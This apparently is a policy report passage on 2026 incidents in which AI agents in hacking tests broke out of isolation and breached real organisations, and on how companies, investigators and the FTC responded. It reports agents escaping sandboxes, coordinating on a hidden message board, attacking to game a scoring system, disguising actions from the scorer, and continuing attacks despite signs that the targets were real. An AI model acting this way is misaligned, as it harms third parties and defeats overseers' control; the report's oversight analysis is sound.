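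Some of these would need changes for AI. Five years is a long time in this industry, so a supervisor might need to move after two, even though each move wastes some knowledge. A long wait before taking an industry job would discourage applicants, whom governments already struggle to attract. Governments could pay former supervisors during the wait, which would cost little for a team of 100.

Examining one issue at several companies looks the most promising. Supervisors could ask all five developers in the same month what share of their agents' actions a monitor checks, and how often the monitor has failed. A supervisor who had grown used to one company's weak answer could then compare it with the other four. Bank regulators made more use of such comparisons after the 2008 financial crisis, when critics said they had watched individual banks closely but missed the dangers that connected them.

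None of the listed remedies would let the public judge the supervisors. Supervisors usually promise confidentiality so that companies will speak freely, which makes it hard to notice if supervisors are too lenient or punish a company the government dislikes. The Center for American Progress wants mandatory disclosure and access to the courts whenever officials restrict a model. A supervision law could include both, and could also require supervisors to publish their criteria in advance and to give public reasons, without technical details, within days of delaying a release. In June 2026 Anthropic's customers could sue, as Legion did, but the government published neither its criteria nor its reasons.

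## The 2026 AI agent breaches: company reports, outside investigators and subpoenas

Testing a model for dangerous abilities can itself do harm. To measure how well a model can hack, a developer turns off some of its safeguards and has it attack practice targets. During tests in 2026, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta reached real systems belonging to other organisations. The companies, a victim, outside investigators and US officials all looked into what happened, so we can compare what each learned and missed.

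### What happened

The most serious breach began with an OpenAI hacking test in July. Its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves) escaped from an isolated environment, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they ran commands on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data. They also broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems, but its products and customers' data were unaffected.

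Anthropic eventually reported four smaller breaches. In each case, Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access, but a configuration error left the model connected.

- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used a login leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records.
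- An unreleased research model broke into outsiders' accounts and stopped when it worked out that they were real.
- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems in January, after it failed to abort its task.

One outside company had built all four tests. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts* says the outlet had reported that summer on breaches at three labs that shared a vendor. Officials who questioned each developer separately could easily have missed the connection.

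### Who learned what, and when

The table begins with the first warning signs inside OpenAI. Most of the early dates come from the technical report OpenAI published in August.

| Date in 2026 | Who learned something | What they learned | How they learned it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | A team at OpenAI | An agent was using an improvised message board, and agents had reached the internet without permission | Its own observation |
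| 27 June | OpenAI's on-call staff | Agents in a hacking test were probing the internal network | A monitoring tool |
| 5 July | OpenAI's incident responders | Agents had taken control of an internal software service | A second alert |
| 16 July | The public | An intruder had broken into Hugging Face | Hugging Face's announcement |
| 20 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face | The intruder was probably a group of OpenAI's agents | Comparing stolen logins |
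| 21 July | The public | OpenAI's models were responsible | OpenAI's announcement |
| 30 July | The public | Claude models had broken into three organisations' systems | Anthropic's announcement |
| 4 August | The public | Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online in a British government test | The AI Security Institute's report |
| August | Anthropic | It had missed the January breach | Preparing records for outside investigators |
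| 26 August | The public | OpenAI had missed earlier warnings, and its agents had worked together | Reports by OpenAI and by outside investigators |

OpenAI's staff saw the first signs about seven weeks before Hugging Face announced the intrusion. Hugging Face detected it without OpenAI's help. OpenAI first contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, as a customer worried about its own data.

Three days later the two companies compared their findings. Hugging Face had already found the address of an OpenAI server in its own investigation, so it might have traced the attack even if OpenAI had said nothing. Victims can be a valuable source for regulators because they have their own records and no reason to protect the developer.

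The AI Security Institute also had to report on its own tests. It had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In another test, the institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had taken two unapproved actions. OpenAI reports that the institute named its own unclear instructions to the agents about internet use as a possible cause. The institute's candour is welcome, but when a government tester causes an incident, someone else also needs to investigate.

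The European Commission had heard about the summer's breaches from OpenAI and Anthropic before the public did.

### OpenAI's two accounts

OpenAI (2026) published its first account on 21 July, a day after it linked its agents to the attack. It called the findings preliminary and promised a technical report, which followed five weeks later.

| Subject | First account, 21 July | Later reports, 26 August |
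|---|---|---|
| Discovery | OpenAI's security team found the activity | Staff had also seen warning signs in May, June and early July |
| Cooperation between agents | Not mentioned | Agents divided up work and shared stolen logins on a message board |
| Purpose of the attack | To obtain solutions to the test | Many agents already had the right answer and wanted to get it past the scoring system |
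| Others affected | Only Hugging Face | Also a customer of the cloud company Modal and a user of another service |

OpenAI had disclosed some of this sooner, reporting in an update on 28 July that agents had used logins for four accounts on other services. But the missed warnings came out last, even though they matter most for judging how well OpenAI controls its models.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) also reported that on 27 June the on-call staff decided that they did not need to stop the test. After the more serious alert on 5 July, OpenAI took the affected service offline, removed the agents' logins and rebuilt it. OpenAI resumed hacking tests on 7 July, and four days later agents were inside Hugging Face's systems.

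OpenAI said the leaders handling the July alert did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. It wrote in the technical report that early signs "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in a blog post published the same day it wrote that they "should have". A regulator would want to know who had seen the signs, whom they had told and who had approved the restart. OpenAI did not name a person or team in either document, and wrote that it was still reviewing its procedures.

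OpenAI wrote in its 28 July update that no model planned for upcoming release had taken part in exploiting Hugging Face. A reader in July could have wrongly concluded that the problem was confined to one abandoned prototype. In August, OpenAI added that a different internal model, from the same family as its next product, Astra, had obtained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. That model had different final training from Astra and wasn't meant for release, so the July statement still holds.

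OpenAI also reported that its current monitoring system would have caught the activity more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is useful but fairly weak evidence, because OpenAI ran the test itself and had improved the monitor after learning what to look for.

### What Anthropic's search missed

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to look for similar cases, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). Anthropic reviewed 141,006 past runs of hacking tests and found three incidents involving six runs. It disclosed them on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's first account.

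The search covered only the runs in which Anthropic believed a model could have reached the internet. In August, while collecting records for METR, staff found that other runs had also had internet access. One of them was the January breach, which had gone unnoticed for about seven months.

Anthropic then searched about 481 million records, more than 3,000 times as many as before. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million records, which Claude reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

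The wider search is reassuring, but it found only four known incidents, which is too few to estimate reliably how many others it could miss. A search that misses one incident in five would still find all four about 41% of the time. Anthropic could measure the miss rate better by planting several hundred invented incidents among the records and counting how many the search finds. A regulator that receives a list of incidents could ask for the result of such a test.

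Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models had written in their reasoning that the targets were part of a simulation. In September it admitted that it should not have used this written reasoning to make such strong claims about what the models believed.

Its staff had rerun Mythos 5 from several points in the record, adding clues that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but mostly kept attacking, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in ways that justified continuing and had acted recklessly to finish its task. In a simulated copy of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models.

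If a regulator had asked Anthropic in July why the breaches happened, it would probably have received an honest but wrong answer. A report filed within days can establish that something happened, but the explanation needs a second deadline some weeks later. Anthropic's checks before release had also given it no warning of misbehaviour this serious.

### Six days inside OpenAI

OpenAI invited outsiders to examine its agents' behaviour. Two employees of METR and one of Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, spent six days at the company (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*).

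OpenAI originally planned a two-day visit. It gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which record an agent's actions and written reasoning. OpenAI had picked them by searching for signs of the break-in. After the investigators pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice. On the last visit, it supplied 1,196 transcripts, which it chose with a simple search for agents that had used the main message board. The investigators had already seen some of these.

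Wijk and colleagues then checked whether the larger set was complete by picking 100 messages from the board at random and looking for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. They estimated that their set included the agents behind well over 95% of the messages, although parts of many transcripts were missing. Any regulator that depends on a company to select its data could use the same method if it has a second record to compare the data against.

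They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. The agents mostly seemed to be looking for details of how the test was scored, a finding that corrected OpenAI's first explanation. Agents often noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had disguised some of their actions, apparently to test, on a small scale, a way to fool the scoring system.

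The investigators had agreed with OpenAI on seven questions, which did not let them examine everything that mattered. OpenAI had added one of the seven, about whether the design of the test had contributed to the incident. The day before the agreement, METR had published the questions it thought such an investigation should answer, which The Decoder summarised. OpenAI's terms left out three of METR's subjects: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

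The terms also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its plans for fixing the problem. The review period began on 26 June, so it did not include the warning signs in May. It did include the 27 June alert, but none of the seven questions covered how staff had responded to it, which the public learned from OpenAI.

Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had to use AI to read them. They used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It made errors that they did not notice for some time, and it often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing. In one case it failed to make clear that an agent had acted maliciously and deceptively. The investigators saw no sign that it had lied to them, but could not rule this out. A regulator doing similar work should have a model from another developer also read at least a sample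 of the records.

The analysis used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. That is more than $65,000 a day, excluding salaries. The sum is small for a frontier developer but large for a public agency that has to investigate several incidents a year, so a law that gives officials access to records should also fund the work of analyzing them.

### The examples Anthropic withheld

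METR's October review of an Anthropic risk report shows how much a few missing examples can matter. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against the company's wishes.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk was low. But they thought it was low mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if one arose.

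Jurkovic and colleagues had read the internal version of the report, which included examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. Those examples led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version could have agreed with the main conclusion but would have trusted the monitoring too much.

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes another omission, an incident that Anthropic removed from its public risk report. Claude, which had read the full text, judged the incident important and thought the company could publish it in some form. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can now demand an outside audit of these reports but had not done so when the article appeared.

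### Who pays the reviewers and who controls publication

METR pays for its work with donations, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*. But the companies it reviews control what it can see and, to some extent, what it can publish. Their terms varied a good deal in 2026.

| Review | What METR could examine | The company's control over publication |
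|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's breach, August | About 1,300 transcripts, the message board and conversations with nine researchers | OpenAI could redact non-public information, but not the general terms of the work |
| Anthropic's claims about misbehaving models, October | The internal risk report only | Anthropic could redact any part or block publication |
| Anthropic's claims about AI speeding up research, November | The private risk report and extensive internal data | Anthropic could redact non-public information, but METR could disclose that it had done so |

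The power to block publication is the most worrying of these terms, because the public might never learn that a review had taken place. In October, Anthropic neither blocked publication nor redacted anything, and its comments led only to minor changes in wording and method. The terms in November were better. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) explains that METR could also reveal whether its findings depended heavily on what Anthropic had removed. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from July's models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

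A company can influence a report without redacting much. Wijk and colleagues' private report had more than 100 pieces of the agents' original reasoning, but OpenAI let them quote only 30 publicly, so they had to paraphrase others. They stated that nothing important to their conclusions was missing except where they had noted it. They also admitted that worries about discouraging companies from inviting investigators in future had affected some drafting and editing decisions, but they still stood by their conclusions.

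Anthropic has since agreed to a broader investigation of its own four breaches. METR has at least eight weeks, can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and can talk to employees, who may share confidential information. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic says it is also giving six METR employees access similar to its own staff's. These terms are an improvement, but a company that offers them can also withdraw them.

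### Questions from Washington

US politicians responded to the breaches with requests that companies may not have to answer. Senator Josh Hawley sent a letter with 16 questions, but a company can decide how much to tell him because only a committee, not a single senator, can issue a subpoena.

Written answers can also mislead unintentionally. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that its incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". It later retreated from that position, according to the critic Nathan Calvin, whose complaints are listed in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the company could have handled the matter better. Congress had therefore received the same mistaken explanation as the public.

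The White House reached an accord on AI in September 2026, and its new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, later demanded reports from developers. It was unclear whether developers had any legal duty to comply. They may well answer anyway, because they have good reason to keep the White House happy after the government took two of Anthropic's models off the market in June. But without a clear legal basis, there is no way to know what counts as a complete answer or what happens to a company that omits something.

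Federal Trade Commission (FTC) chairman Andrew Ferguson also sits on the task force, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*. A developer might reasonably suspect that whatever it told the task force would reach the agency investigating it. The White House could have reduced that worry by stating who could read the reports and for what purpose.

### The Trade Commission's demands

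The FTC, which enforces US consumer protection law, had clearer powers. On 14 October it sent demands to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy*. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* reports that an agency spokesperson confirmed the demands, part of an investigation begun that summer.

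Each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered safety incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic subpoenaed by FTC over AI safety incidents and consumer harms* adds that the agency was examining whether the companies had taken reasonable precautions and whether they had made misleading safety claims. The agency also planned to question senior executives under oath. Later in October, Axios reported that the FTC had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

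These demands, which news reports called subpoenas, are formally civil investigative demands. They differ from the orders the FTC sends when it studies an industry. In January 2024, it used study orders to ask Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI about their investments and partnerships (O'Brien, 2024, *FTC opens investigation into Big Tech's partnerships with leading AI startups*). In 2025, it sent more study orders to companies that run chatbots, including OpenAI, Meta, Google, xAI, Character.ai and Snap. It asked how they designed their chatbots' personalities, protected children, made money from users' attention and handled personal data (Jacobs, *FTC investigates OpenAI, Meta, Google over potential chatbot harm*).

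| | Industry study | Civil investigative demand |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To learn how an industry works | To find out whether someone has broken the law |
| Recipients | Usually several companies, with much the same questions | Anyone who may hold relevant evidence |
| What the agency can demand | Written reports and answers | Documents, written answers and testimony under oath |
| Usual result | A public report | A lawsuit, a settlement or a closed case |

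Companies must answer both, and the FTC can open a case based on what it learns in a study. A study would have been better for comparing developers. The FTC could have asked every frontier developer, including Meta, the same questions about how it isolates its hacking tests, how often agents have escaped and who can stop a test. The answers would have shown whether OpenAI and Anthropic were unusually careless or unusually open.

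The October demands are better suited to finding out what particular people knew. Investigators could ask OpenAI for the messages its staff exchanged on 27 June, then question those who let the test continue. According to Axios's source, the agency also planned to send demands to other organisations. The vendor that built Anthropic's faulty tests would be an obvious choice, because its records would show what it told Anthropic about internet access.

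Consumer law is an awkward basis for such an inquiry. OpenAI never sold the model that led the attack on Hugging Face, so it had no customers to mislead about that model. The FTC could still argue that a company that advertises its commitment to safety deceives customers if its internal practices are poor. This argument might succeed, but the inquiry would then focus on advertising and privacy, when the main danger was in a research environment.

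Investigation material normally stays confidential unless a case goes to court. The public may therefore learn less from the answers to 50 pages of compulsory questions than it did from OpenAI's voluntary report.

### Do subpoenas punish companies for reporting themselves?

OpenAI and Anthropic published a great deal about their own failures and then faced federal demands, so other developers may decide it is safer not to search their old test records. The Next Web reports that Anthropic discloses such failures partly to get competitors to check for the same problems, but if checking is likely to lead to an investigation, competitors have less reason to do it. Anthropic has said that the FTC's inquiry could bring significant costs.

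Ferguson suggested in September that developers should be liable for harm when agents they instruct in a hacking test attack someone. That would encourage companies to isolate their tests properly, but it could also make some of them test less, since a company that never measures its models' hacking ability cannot cause this kind of accident. Making liability depend on how carefully a company had isolated the test would keep most of the benefit and discourage testing less.

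The worry about self-reporting applies more to Anthropic than to OpenAI. Hugging Face had already announced the attack and had evidence pointing to OpenAI, so OpenAI could not have expected to keep its part secret for long. Anthropic found its first three incidents by searching its own records, and could probably have kept them secret for some time. If the FTC treats both companies alike, it will give other developers little reason to search as Anthropic did.

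However, both companies' voluntary accounts had important gaps. OpenAI's first report omitted three earlier warnings. Anthropic missed a breach and misjudged the cause of the others. METR's investigators at OpenAI could not ask how staff had responded to the alerts. Such gaps can arise without bad faith, because a company under pressure to publish quickly will report what it already understands and has little reason to begin with its own worst decisions.

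A subpoena would have filled only some of these gaps. A demand in July for OpenAI's security alerts would have produced the 27 June alert, because the company already had a record of it. The same demand to Anthropic would not have revealed the January breach, because Anthropic did not know about it. It came to light because outsiders had asked for a broad set of records and someone had to assemble them. Finding incidents that a company does not know about takes a search that outsiders help to design.

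The FTC could protect voluntary reporting without giving up its investigation. It could announce that it will seek lower penalties from companies that report an incident promptly, preserve the records and correct their mistakes, and higher ones from those that wait to be found out. Anthropic's September correction would then count in its favour.

US aviation goes further by separating accident investigation from punishment. The National Transportation Safety Board can demand evidence after a plane crash, but it cannot fine the airline, and people suing for damages cannot use its reports in court. The aviation regulator can still impose penalties. In July, a similar board for AI could have questioned OpenAI's staff about the 27 June alert, while their memories were fresh and before the company had settled on its public account.
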